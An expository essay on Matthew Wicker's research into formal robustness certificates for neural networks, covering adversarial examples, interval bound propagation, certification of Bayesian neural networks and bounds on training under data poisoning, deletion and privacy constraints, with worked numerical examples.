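# Matthew Wicker's case for formal guarantees in trustworthy AI

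## Why Wicker asks for proofs and not only tests

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Computer scientists developed it for handwritten programs. In the past decade they have extended it to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. A proof about a network starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A computed proof that the specification holds for every case in a stated set is called a certificate.

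Matthew Wicker, a lecturer at Imperial College London, develops methods for computing such certificates. He earned his doctorate at Oxford under Marta Kwiatkowska, who works on formal verification. In 2025 he was also a research associate at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. STAI CDT, a British doctoral training centre in safe and trusted AI, hosted a talk by him in February 2025. Its announcement, *Proving the Robustness of Learning Algorithms* (2025), describes his group's focus as "formal guarantees of trustworthiness for machine learning and artificially intelligent systems".

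Wicker makes his case for proof in several texts. The fullest version is in his doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), and the shortest is in the 2025 seminar abstract. The rest comes from papers he co-wrote between 2017 and October 2026, and the statements in those papers are his co-authors' as well as his.

### From finding failures to excluding them

Most of this work is motivated by adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. The problem drew wide attention in about 2013, when researchers found they could fool a leading image classifier on nearly every picture they gave it. Changes of about 1/255 of the brightness range, too small for a person to see, reduced such classifiers to random guessing. Wicker defines robustness using two sets. Let T be a set of inputs around a given input x, for instance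 all pictures that differ from x by at most 1/255 in each colour value, and let S be the set of safe outputs. The network is robust at x if it maps every member of T into S, and any member of T that it maps outside S is an adversarial example.

Wicker began by looking for adversarial examples. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017), presented at a verification conference in 2018, describes a program that searches for them without access to the network's weights or design. An older image-processing algorithm first marks the features a human eye is likely to notice. The search then runs as a game between two players. One picks a feature, and the other picks a pixel near it and pushes that pixel to an extreme value. They repeat this until the network changes its answer. A sampling procedure steers the game towards the smallest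 change that works.

Wicker and colleagues tested the program on a network that had won a public contest for recognising traffic lights in dashboard-camera images, with an accuracy above 90%. Each image consists of 37,632 numbers. Across 1,000 images, the program changed the network's answer by altering an average of 4.85 of those numbers, and the search took about 0.3 seconds per image. They then tried to make the network wrongly answer green, the most dangerous mistake. The program succeeded on all 500 or so images that the network had not already classified as green, altering an average of 3.23 numbers, roughly one pixel. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence. Wicker and colleagues concede that such cases are somewhat artificial, since a car's controller would also use other sensors. Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees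 for data-driven policy synthesis*, still showed the red-light picture on a slide next to the statement that high-stakes applications need provable guarantees.

A search of this kind can show that a network is unsafe by finding one counterexample, but failing to find one normally doesn't show that the network is safe. The 2017 paper gives conditions under which it does. Suppose the network's confidence can change by at most ħ for each unit of change in the image, and must change by at least ℓ before the network's answer changes. The search then needs to check only images on a grid with spacing 2ℓ/ħ or less. If the network misclassifies no grid image, and the neighbourhoods of the grid images cover the whole region, it misclassifies no image between them either.

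The difficulty is the size of the game, which the authors put at roughly 50,000 to the power 100 states for full-size photographs. They also allow the user to estimate ℓ from training and test data. Because ℓ is a minimum, an estimate from a sample can be too high but not too low, so a guarantee that uses an estimated ℓ still depends on tests.

### A certificate worked by hand

Verification computes an enclosure of every output the network can produce on T and checks whether that enclosure lies inside S, instead of searching T for one bad input. The simplest method in Wicker's papers is interval bound propagation (IBP), which encloses the outputs by passing a lower and an upper bound for each quantity through the network.

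For example, suppose a network receives two inputs, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5. Its two hidden units compute h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The network's decision is right if the margin m = h2 − h1 is positive. Here h1 is 0.5, h2 is 1.5 and m is 1, so the decision is right.

If each input can vary by up to 0.1, x1 lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 in [0.4, 0.6]. The difference x1 − x2 is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so h1 lies in [0.3, 0.7]. The same arithmetic puts h2 in [1.3, 1.7]. The margin is then at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. Since 0.6 is positive, this calculation is a certificate for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box.

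With a variation of 0.3, the method fails to prove that the margin m stays positive. IBP puts h1 in [0, 1.1] and h2 in [0.9, 2.1], which gives m the interval [−0.2, 2.1], even though m never falls below 0.4. The interval is too wide because IBP does not account for the two hidden units sharing their inputs. Its lower bound combines the lowest h2, which requires x1 = 0.7, with the highest h1, which requires x1 = 1.3, but x1 cannot have both values at once.

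| Allowed change to each input | Margin according to IBP | True range of the margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.6, 1.4] | [0.8, 1.2] | Certificate |
| 0.3 | [−0.2, 2.1] | [0.4, 1.6] | No certificate, though every decision is right |
| 0.6 | [−1.4, 2.7] | [−0.2, 2.2] | No certificate, and adversarial examples exist |

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a system that violates the specification. IBP is sound because its interval always contains the true range. A verifier is complete if it certifies every system that meets the specification. The middle row shows that IBP is not complete. A user cannot tell the middle row from the last by looking only at IBP's output.

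A complete method would handle the middle row by cases. If x1 is at least x2, then m equals 2·x2, which is at least 0.4. If x1 is smaller than x2, then m equals x1 + x2, which is at least 0.9. But each further hidden unit can double the number of cases, and the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large instances in reasonable time. IBP takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary run of the network. One compromise is to cut the range of x1 in half at 1.0 and run IBP on each half. This gives a lower bound of 0.1 both times, which is enough for a certificate.

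Wicker describes attack algorithms as the reverse of IBP: complete but not sound. If a user reads "no failure found" as a pass, every safe network passes, and so do some unsafe ones. For his purposes, passing an unsafe network is a worse error than failing to certify a safe one. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, call soundness the "raison d'être of formal methods". Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, reserve "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete, and use "certification" for methods that are sound but not complete. The thesis uses "verification" for any sound method.

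### The argument in four premises

Wicker does not number his premises, but his statements fit together as follows:

1. Learned models are opaque and fail in many ways.
2. Passing a finite set of tests does not exclude a failure.
3. Safety-critical use requires the exclusion of certain failures.
4. Certificates can exclude them.

The seminar abstract quoted by STAI CDT opens with the claim that the "black-box nature" of learning algorithms and "their many failure modes" make them hard to deploy in safety-critical domains. According to the thesis, this is because people use learning for tasks they cannot specify well enough to program, such as reading a medical scan, and the lack of a precise specification also stops them from checking the learned program.

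This seems right, though "black box" can mislead. IBP requires every weight of the network, but we lack an account of the weights that a person could read and review. Opacity in that sense is a reason to want a proof, though it also helps make proofs hard, as Kwiatkowska notes. The evidence of near-universal failure comes from networks that nobody had trained to resist attack. Later training methods improved resistance considerably, so the claim that networks "fail in many ways" holds up better than the claim that they "fail on nearly every input".

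Finite tests cannot rule out a failure, and the history of the field shows that this also matters in practice. Wicker recounts a series of defences that withstood existing attacks but failed against later ones. For example, networks trained against a one-step attack were only slightly more robust than undefended networks against an attack that took many smaller steps. The one-step attack jumps straight to the edge of the allowed region, so it can miss an adversarial example that lies halfway. The summary of *Towards Verification of Neural Systems in Safety-Critical Applications*, a talk by Wicker's Imperial College London colleague Alessio Lomuscio, also describes testing as "inherently limited in coverage".

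Finite tests can exclude a failure if something is known about how the network behaves between them, and the 2017 paper uses this to connect testing to proof. In the small network above, a change of 0.15 in both inputs can move the margin by at most 0.3. With inputs varying by 0.3, nine tests on a three-by-three grid leave no point further than 0.15 from a tested one in either input. The lowest margin among the nine is 0.4, so the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere, and the tests and the bound on the slope together prove that no failure exists. For a traffic-light image, the same method would test three values for each of 37,632 numbers, and the number of tests would be almost 18,000 digits long. The premise that finite tests cannot exclude a failure therefore holds for networks that process images because of their scale, but it is weaker for a controller with four or five inputs.

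The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the easiest to dispute. In the thesis, Wicker calls proof of safety against adversarial examples a prerequisite for using any neural network in a safety-critical setting, and writes that deployment without a formal proof or guarantee would be "either infeasible or imprudent". But such deployment has been feasible. Sosnin and colleagues themselves begin from the spread of machine learning into critical applications such as healthcare and autonomous driving, and Kwiatkowska observes that the uptake of certification lags behind. Whether it is imprudent is a judgement about acceptable risk, which no theorem about networks can settle.

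Near the end of his thesis, Wicker says that airborne collision avoidance needs strong and certain assurances, while yacht design may need only a loose notion of robustness. His former supervisor, Kwiatkowska, goes further in one respect by calling it too strict to require the absence of all adversarial examples. She prefers to bound their probability and let the model answer "don't know". The premise that someone should exclude a wrong output in advance is most persuasive where a single wrong output can kill people and nothing downstream would catch it. The red light classified as green meets the first condition, but whether anything would catch the error depends on the rest of the car.

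Certificates can "formally rule out the existence of adversarial examples", in the words of the seminar abstract, and the arithmetic above does this on a small scale. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) do it for a photograph of a 50 km/h sign. They prove that their model, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, gives the class "speed limit" a probability of at least 0.81 on every image within 2/255 of the original in each colour value. The model had only two classes to choose from, but no number of ordinary tests could have established this bound.

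A certificate covers only the inputs in its stated set. The 2017 attack pushed one pixel to an extreme value, far outside a limit of 2/255, so a certificate with that limit would not have excluded the failure that did so much to motivate the work. Excluding it would take a different specification, with a separate box for each of the 12,544 pixels in a traffic-light image. The abstract moves rather quickly from "many failure modes" to methods that guarantee "safe behavior". A certificate guarantees the absence of one failure that somebody has written down, and it leaves open whether anyone can write down the right specification. Wicker and colleagues point out that the same format of input set and output set can also express certain fairness requirements, but their experiments cover only robustness.

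### Why not random testing with a confidence bound?

An engineer might accept all of this and still think random testing is enough. If test inputs are drawn at random from the conditions of use and the true failure rate is p, the chance of N passes in a row is (1 − p)^N. After N passes without a failure, the engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N. For 3,000 tests, that bound is 0.1%. The calculation does not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, and an engineer can do it without access to the weights. For many products, a figure like that is all anyone asks for, and it is more than most certificates can offer for a large model.

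But the bound covers only inputs drawn the way the tests were drawn, and an adversary does not choose inputs at random. If the inputs of the small network can vary by 0.51, its decision is wrong whenever x2 is zero or less, which is just under 1% of the box. A hundred random tests would have about a 37% chance of missing this region. An attacker who follows the slope of the margin lowers x2 as far as it will go and finds the failure in one step. The full-size traffic-light network has the same problem. Its accuracy above 90% was a fair measure of performance on images from ordinary driving, but the search still produced a false green on every image where it was tried.

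Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing, even without an adversary. By the same formula, supporting a failure rate below one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure. Wicker makes a related complaint when he writes that admitting some probability of failure "can be unsatisfactory" in collision avoidance. He is discussing a method that samples network weights from a distribution, rather than sampling inputs from the world, so his remark supports this argument only by analogy.

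The reply is much weaker where nobody chooses the inputs with bad intent and a failure does little harm, as perhaps in yacht design. It is also limited because most of the certificates are local: each covers only the neighbourhood of one given input. A developer who reports the share of test images that have a certificate is still relying on a sample to draw conclusions about new images, even though each proof covers every input in its neighbourhood. Small systems can avoid this reliance on a sample. For collision-avoidance networks with about 5,000 parameters, Wicker and colleagues report that they can verify key properties in under a second, fast enough to divide the entire range of possible situations into small cells and check them all.

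Wicker uses tests as well as proofs. He started out by building a testing tool, and in his thesis he routinely runs an attack alongside a certificate, because the attack gives an upper bound on a network's robustness and the certificate gives a lower bound. Sosnin and colleagues write that provable techniques should "complement empirical performance testing". Wicker also accepts statistical guarantees. The main theorem of Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker uses certificates to bound the expected gap between a model's performance in training and in deployment, and it holds only with a chosen probability because the training data are a sample. In that paper, they object to numerical approximations that make a bound look tighter but leave it unsound.

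## What Bayesian uncertainty contributes to a guarantee

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a fixed value for each one. Training starts from a broad distribution, the prior, and shifts probability towards weights that fit the data, which produces the posterior. The BNN predicts by averaging the outputs of networks drawn from the posterior. These networks tend to agree on inputs that resemble the training data and can disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement gives an estimate of the model's uncertainty.

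Wicker and colleagues consider Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) attractive for safety-critical use because a system can take the network's uncertainty into account when it makes a prediction. For example, a diagnostic program could pass an uncertain scan to a doctor. They also see an intuitive link between uncertainty and adversarial examples, since the sampled networks may disagree about an altered image.

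But the uncertainty estimate is an output of the model, and an attacker can manipulate it. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) trained BNNs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, then mixed the digits with pictures of clothing. A good BNN should be uncertain about the clothing and reject it. They measured average accuracy on the remaining inputs as the BNN rejected more of the uncertain ones. The score was about 84% without an attack, compared with 50% for random rejection. When they altered the clothing pictures to lower the BNN's uncertainty, the BNNs rejected real digits and kept the clothing, and the score fell to between 15% and 20% for three training methods and to 47% for the most exact one.

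Wicker and his co-authors want certificates for uncertainty as well as for correct answers. In a 2023 preprint, they take an input that belongs to none of the model's classes and prove that the model gives every class a probability below a chosen threshold on any nearby input. For a model with two classes of traffic sign and a threshold of 0.55, they certified uncertainty on 398 of 400 images of random noise, 8 of 10 nonsense signs and 9 of 10 foreign signs. A model that was never confident would pass every test of this kind, so certified uncertainty is useful only in a model that also has certificates for correct answers. This model classified only 72% of real test signs correctly.

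### Two meanings of robustness

For a BNN, "the network meets the specification" can mean two things. As before, let T be the set of inputs and S the set of safe outputs, and write f_w for the network with weights w. Probabilistic robustness is

Prob over w from the posterior that f_w(x) lies in S for all x in T.

In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues introduced a method for computing a guaranteed lower bound on this number. A sampled network counts towards the number only if it is safe on all of T. Decision robustness is a yes-or-no property of the BNN's final decision, which averages over the posterior. It holds if that decision lies in S for every x in T.

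A BNN's decision can be right throughout T even when its probabilistic robustness is zero. Suppose there are two classes and the posterior consists of three equally likely networks. Each network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 everywhere in T except at one input, where it gives 0.3, and this weak input is different for each network. Every network misclassifies its weak input, so none is safe on all of T and probabilistic robustness is zero. But the BNN averages the three probabilities, which gives the right class (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3 = 0.7 at each weak input, so its decision is right throughout T.

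Conversely, the decision can be wrong even when probabilistic robustness is high. If 98% of the networks give the right class a probability of 0.501 and the other 2% give it zero, probabilistic robustness is 0.98, but the average is 0.491 and the decision is wrong. Decision robustness is the property that matters for a system that acts on the average. In the published version of the later paper (2024), Wicker and colleagues choose it for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays because of the stakes.

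### Adding up boxes of weights

The certification method draws a set of weights from the posterior and builds a box around it by letting each weight vary within a margin. It then applies IBP with intervals for the weights as well as the inputs. The product of a weight and an input is smallest and largest at endpoints of their intervals, so the method needs to check only four combinations of endpoints. If the resulting output interval lies inside S, every network in the box is safe on all of T, and the method keeps the box. After many draws, it adds up the posterior probabilities of the kept boxes. If the boxes are disjoint, the sum is a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. Wicker later reused such boxes to certify training and model updates.

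For example, a model f(x) = wx might have a normal posterior over its single weight w, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. A weight is safe if f(x) > 0.5 for every x in [0.9, 1.1]. Every weight in the box [0.6, 1.4] is safe, because the smallest possible output is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The box extends two standard deviations to each side of the mean, so a weight drawn from the posterior is safe with probability at least 0.954. The exact probability is about 0.987, since a weight is safe whenever it exceeds 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556.

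Adding the boxes [0.56, 0.6] and [1.4, 2], which are also safe, narrows the gap by raising the lower bound to 0.986. The later certification paper adds upper bounds, which use boxes in which every weight violates the specification. Every weight in [0, 0.55] fails at x = 0.9, and this box contains about 0.012 of the posterior probability, so probabilistic robustness is at most 0.988.

For decision robustness, the method weights the worst output in each box by the box's probability, rather than sorting boxes into safe and unsafe ones. It assumes the worst possible output for the rest of the posterior. If the boxes hold 95% of the posterior and the probability of the right class never falls below 0.9 inside them, its average probability is at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

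With many weights, this method can greatly understate robustness. Suppose the model multiplies x by the average of 100 independent weights, each with the same distribution as before. A box that extends two standard deviations for each weight is still safe, but its probability is now 0.954 to the power 100, which is less than 1%. A box of three standard deviations holds about 76%, but it fails the check because it includes the case where all 100 weights are 0.4. The widest symmetrical box that passes holds about 7% of the posterior. The true probabilistic robustness is almost exactly 1, since the average of 100 weights is hardly ever far from 1.

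Adding boxes helps, but the space of weights has very many directions to cover. Wicker and colleagues estimate that, for a given precision, the number of samples has to grow with the square of the number of hidden units. They say the main limitation of their approach is that it has to divide up the space of weights, which isn't necessary for an ordinary network.

### What the method has certified

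The 2020 paper tested the method on a BNN that advises pilots whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The BNN had 512 hidden units, used four numbers describing the encounter to choose among nine advisories, and was right on 91% of test cases. Two specifications required a strong "descend" or "climb" advisory throughout certain regions, and the method gave lower bounds of 0.974 and 0.970 on probabilistic robustness. Two others prohibited those advisories in regions where they would be wrong, and both bounds were 0.9999. The calculations took between 26 and 136 seconds. A tighter method, which encloses each layer between linear functions instead of constants, raised the first two bounds to 0.980 and 0.987 but took about five times as long.

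On MNIST, the same authors certified probabilistic robustness above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images, using a BNN with two hidden layers of 256 units. The specification was very weak, since it allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.001 of the brightness range, about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record. For a larger BNN, with 512 units in each layer, the bounds were tight, and their average was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks.

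Training for robustness made much stronger specifications possible. Ordinary Bayesian training favours weights that give the right label a high probability on each training example. In *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021) replaced that probability with a weighted average, with a quarter of the weight on the original example and three quarters on the worst case that IBP allowed nearby. They certified up to 75% of the MNIST test images against changes of 0.1, compared with none under ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figure rose from close to zero to about 50% for changes of 1/255, and the average certified distance roughly doubled.

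They also tried training on examples from an attack program, which gave about 80% accuracy against that attack on MNIST but still no certificates. A certificate of zero does not show that a network is unsafe, so part of the gain from training with IBP may come from making networks easier to verify. With the change in training, the posterior also reflects a designer's preference for robust weights as well as the evidence in the data.

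In the 2023 preprint, Wicker and colleagues returned to collision avoidance, this time with horizontal turns. They divided the whole input space into about 1.8 million cells and checked the 40 BNNs that made up the system. They counted a cell as safe if more than 98% of the posterior gave the right advisory throughout it, and unsafe if less than 5% did. About 74% of cells were safe, 21% were unsafe and 6% were undecided. The system's accuracy was 92%, so they estimated that about 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust.

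The strong left and strong right turns did worst, with 53% and 55% of cells certified safe. The authors suspect that these advisories had too few training examples, and suggest collecting more. This is perhaps the most useful result in the BNN papers, because it shows where the system is weak as well as how often it passes. The full calculation took 61 hours.

Images were harder to certify. In the same preprint, robust training allowed certificates for 53.8% of 250 traffic-sign images with changes of up to 2/255, but the authors acknowledge that accuracy was too low for deployment. Ordinary training reached 98% accuracy but gave no certificates. The published version reports a different model, with three classes and 96% accuracy, but its guarantees are informative only for changes of up to 0.001, about an eighth of the earlier limit. For chest X-rays, the bounds remained informative at 128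 by 128 pixels, though they weakened as resolution rose.

### Would sampling the networks be enough?

Before the box method, Wicker had worked on statistical guarantees for BNNs. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) estimates the probability that an adversarial example exists. Wicker and several of the same researchers, with Rhiannon Michelmore as first author, applied statistical guarantees to BNNs that steer a car. These methods sample networks from the posterior and estimate a probability to within a chosen error, at a chosen confidence level. The box method's bound holds for the whole posterior if its arithmetic is correct, so it has no confidence level. Wicker and colleagues argue that statistical bounds may not be enough where safety requires worst-case guarantees.

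The case for boxes is weaker here than the case for proofs over inputs, because an adversary can choose an input, but the weights are drawn at random from a known distribution, as a statistical guarantee assumes. About 26,500 draws are enough to estimate probabilistic robustness to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, however many weights the BNN has. With about 107,000 draws, the chance of a larger error falls to one in a billion. Each sampled network still has to be checked on all of T, so sampling removes the need for a proof over weights but not for one over inputs. In the example with 100 weights, sampling would soon give an estimate near 100%. The widest symmetrical box gives 7%, and a lopsided box that also includes all the larger weights, which are safe in this example, gives about 27%.

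A developer can also avoid the remaining chance of error by drawing a fixed set of networks once and always using their average. The 2021 paper certifies BNNs in this way, and its guarantees are exact for that fixed average. If the system draws new networks for every prediction, the paper uses confidence intervals instead. Boxes are worth using when someone needs a statement about the whole posterior, or about every network within a range of weights.

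### A probability about networks

A probabilistic robustness of 0.97 means that 97% of the posterior consists of networks that are safe on every input in T, not that the system fails in 3% of encounters. It does not measure how often inputs from T occur, and it counts a network that fails at a single point in T the same as one that fails everywhere in T. For the same reason, certifying 74% of collision-avoidance cells as safe does not mean that 74% of real encounters would go well.

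The posterior is also an approximation, because nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network. Variational inference, which needs less computation than the other main method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), fits a simple distribution, usually a separate normal curve for each weight. HMC produces a list of sampled networks that approaches the true posterior if it runs long enough, but in practice it is limited to networks with a few hundred thousand weights. The certificate is sound for whichever approximation is used. With HMC, each box shrinks to a single network, and the certificate covers the sampled networks rather than the distribution they represent.

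Making the model overconfident can raise its probabilistic robustness. In the example with one weight, halving the standard deviation to 0.1 raises it from 0.987 to more than 0.99999, though nothing about the world has changed. Similarly, in the published certification paper, one inference method consistently received lower certified values. Wicker and colleagues suggest that its wider posterior was the cause, because wider weight intervals loosen the bounds. Anyone who reads the certified probability as a measure of safety first needs separate evidence that the posterior's spread is about right.

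The probability has a more direct meaning when the BNN models a physical system. In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues consider a controller that must reach a goal and avoid unsafe states in an environment it has had to learn. Uncertainty over the weights then represents uncertainty about how the environment will respond, though the result still depends on the quality of the posterior.

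### Do BNNs resist attacks anyway?

An earlier, stronger claim for BNNs was that averaging over the posterior protects them from many attacks without any certificate. Most attacks use the gradient, which shows how the model's error changes as each part of the input changes. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020, with Wicker as joint first author) proved a version of the claim for an idealised case with unlimited data, extremely large networks, perfect training and a prior that favours no weights over others. Realistic images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible images. In the idealised case, all the trained networks agree on that surface but differ away from it. For every network whose error rises in some direction off the surface, there is an equally probable one whose error falls by the same amount.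 The gradients therefore cancel in the average, and the attack has no direction to follow.

The authors then attacked real BNNs, with a limit of 0.1 on the change to each pixel, and reported accuracies of up to 97% on MNIST. Feng and colleagues examined the code and found errors in the attacks. The code averaged the gradients of separate networks instead of taking the gradient of the error of the averaged prediction. It also applied the final step that turns scores into probabilities twice, and very large scores caused many gradients to be computed as zero. With these errors corrected, the robustness disappeared:

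| BNN training method | Attack | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | One step | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | Many small steps | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | One step | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | Many small steps | 93.8% | 0.1% |

The original results already suggested that the gradient attacks were weak. Carbone and colleagues also changed each pixel by 0.1 in a random direction, which reduced the accuracy of the HMC-trained BNN to 85%. The gradient attacks did no better than these random changes, which they took as support for the theorem. But the random changes were within the same limit as the attacks, so the BNN's robust accuracy could not have been above 85%, and the figure of 97% was too high because the attack was weak.

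Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem, but in new tests with standard attack limits, they found no significant difference in robustness between BNNs and ordinary networks. Carbone and colleagues had themselves warned that the ideal limit is never reached in practice and that they had no rigorous way to tell how close a real BNN comes to it.

After the correction, there is one less reason to choose a BNN and more reason to certify one. By 2021, Wicker and colleagues had already written that attacks could easily fool BNNs trained with modern approximate methods, and that HMC's apparent resistance to one attack did not rule out another attack succeeding. The certificates do not rely on the faulty attack code. In the 2023 collision-avoidance tests, HMC received higher average lower bounds than variational inference, but this compares two kinds of BNN on a small problem and doesn't show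 that BNNs in general are robust.

### Later verifiers

*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patane and colleagues, 2023) reduces the looseness that comes from boxes of weights. It treats the BNN as a random process that passes from layer to layer, and bounds the range of its predictions one layer at a time. Two of its four authors, Andrea Patane and Luca Laurenti, also worked on the box method. The newer approach may help because, as in the example with 100 weights, the distribution of the average is narrow and easy to describe even though a box around all 100 weights is not. Wicker and colleagues accept that the method is more precise, but point out that it covers only decision robustness.

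In 2024, Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio developed a verifier for probabilistic robustness that uses mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation technique that can handle the separate cases created by ReLU units. An earlier method by Berrada and colleagues requires each weight to have a limited range, which excludes the normal distributions that most BNNs use. Wicker and colleagues defend their own framework as broader because it handles both kinds of robustness, normal distributions and the convolutional networks common in image recognition. A user who needs only one kind of robustness may do better with a specialised verifier.

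## How far the proofs scale, from trained models to training itself

The collision-avoidance BNN had 512 hidden units, while even a small language model has about a billion weights. A common objection to formal verification is that it cannot scale to models of that size. Wicker's group has since also taken on the harder problem of proving things about training. Such a proof has to cover every model that training could have produced from different data.

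The group copes with scale in three ways. It accepts bounds that are sound but incomplete, because they take little computation. It certifies regions of weights once and then reuses them, and its proofs often cover only part of a model.

### Why the bounds loosen

Because IBP ignores shared inputs, its error compounds from layer to layer. Suppose one layer turns two quantities a and b into a + b and a − b. The next layer takes half the sum and half the difference of these, which gives back a and b. If a and b can each move by 0.1 in either direction, IBP calculates that a + b and a − b can each move by 0.2. It then calculates that the recovered a and b can also move by 0.2, although they are the same numbers as before. Ten such pairs of layers would widen the bounds about a thousandfold without changing the true range. The resulting bounds would be vacuous, meaning true but too loose to be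 useful.

Training makes this worse. Each update runs the network forwards to get its outputs and backwards to get its gradients, and the next update starts from the resulting weights. For computing bounds, a thousand updates are like a network thousands of layers deep.

### Enclosing a training run

Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) encloses every set of weights that training could produce if the data were changed within stated limits. In ordinary training, each update takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which shows how the error changes with each weight. It then moves the weights against the average gradient by a small multiple, the learning rate. AGT repeats this with intervals:

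1. Pass each example through the network with an interval for every weight, to enclose the outputs.
2. Work backwards from the outputs to enclose each example's gradient.
3. Enclose the average gradient, allowing for up to n changed examples in the batch.
4. Apply the update to the lower and upper limits of each weight.

For example, take a single weight of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of four examples with gradients 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5, so the ordinary update gives a weight of 0.95. Suppose an attacker can replace one example with anything. Its gradient could be arbitrarily large, so training has to clip every gradient to a fixed range, here [−1, 1]. The lowest possible average comes from replacing the 0.8 with −1, which gives (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 − 1)/4 = 0.05. The highest comes from replacing the 0.2 with 1, which gives 0.7. The new weight therefore lies in [0.93,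 0.995].

With 100 examples, 25 for each of the four gradients, replacing one example has much less influence. The average gradient lies in [0.482, 0.508] and the new weight lies in about [0.9492, 0.9518], which is 25 times narrower than the interval with four examples.

The next update starts from an interval, which makes AGT's bounds loose. Suppose each example's gradient is the weight minus the example's label, with labels of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. After ten updates on the batch of four, replacing one example could have put the weight anywhere between about 0.49 and 0.96. AGT's interval, [0.27, 1.19], is about twice as wide. In real training, a higher weight has a higher gradient and so takes a larger step down, which pulls different runs together. AGT combines the highest weight with the lowest weight's gradients, so its limits move apart. With the batch of 100, its interval is still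 only about 0.04 wide after ten updates.

Sosnin and colleagues found the same pattern in practice, with useful guarantees often requiring large batches or few passes through the data. Their experiments used one to ten passes. They give two more reasons the guarantees are loose. AGT picks the worst examples separately for each weight, though a real attacker has to pick the same examples for all weights. It also allows n changes in every batch, even if the attacker can make only n in total. The guarantee also assumes that the order of the data, the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate stay fixed.

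They measured how much these shortcuts widen the intervals on a model with ten parameters and 128 training examples, where an attacker could flip one label. With IBP, the widths of the ten intervals added up to 339.7, and the calculation took 2.2 seconds. An exact optimisation method brought the total down to 15.3 but took 54 minutes, even though the model was far smaller than anything in commercial use. Retraining the model with every possible flip confirmed that the exact limits were attainable, so the IBP total was about 22 times too wide.

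### Poisoned, deleted and private data

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to damage a model. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues trained a small network to predict household electricity use from about two million records. Their bound on its error remained informative even when an attacker could slightly alter every record. Wider and deeper networks gave weaker bounds.

A test on retinal scans is closer to how a hospital might use such a guarantee. The researchers trained a network without the rarest class of scan, then fine-tuned it on that class, whose labels an attacker might have corrupted. The attacker had to mislabel at least 600 scans per batch, 20% of those in the new class, before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original network. Below that number, fine-tuning on the untrusted labels was provably no worse than leaving the network alone. The guarantee was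 weaker when the attacker could alter the images, since small changes to about 500 of them were enough to lower the guaranteed accuracy to the same level.

AGT's advantage over rival methods is mainly speed. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, AGT computed its bounds in a few seconds. An older method, which trains 3,000 models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, took about 20 hours. But the older method gave stronger guarantees in every case tested.

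AGT can also certify the effect of deleting people's data at their request. Removing an example has less effect than replacing it. In the batch of four, the average gradient would lie in [0.4, 0.6] and the new weight in [0.94, 0.96]. If a certificate shows that a prediction would stay the same after retraining without any n examples, an operator could keep using the model for that prediction until there are more than n deletion requests. This is not deletion in the usual sense, since the weights still bear traces of the data.

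The privacy goal is to stop anyone from using a model's outputs to learn about a person in its training data. Differential privacy requires that changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. One way to achieve this is to add random noise to each prediction. The standard amount of noise is chosen as if one person's data could flip any prediction, which is far too pessimistic for most predictions.

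With AGT, the noise can depend on how stable a prediction is. If no k replacements can change the prediction, the noise can have a scale of 6e^(−εk/6)/ε, compared with 1/ε for the standard method. At ε = 1, a prediction that withstands 10 replacements gains nothing because its noise has a scale of 1.13, while one that withstands 50 needs a scale of only 0.0014. The comparison is rough because the two methods draw noise from different distributions, but it shows why the gain is concentrated in predictions far from the decision boundary. In tests that included film reviews and retinal scans, accuracy stayed close to its noise-free level at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the standard method needed.

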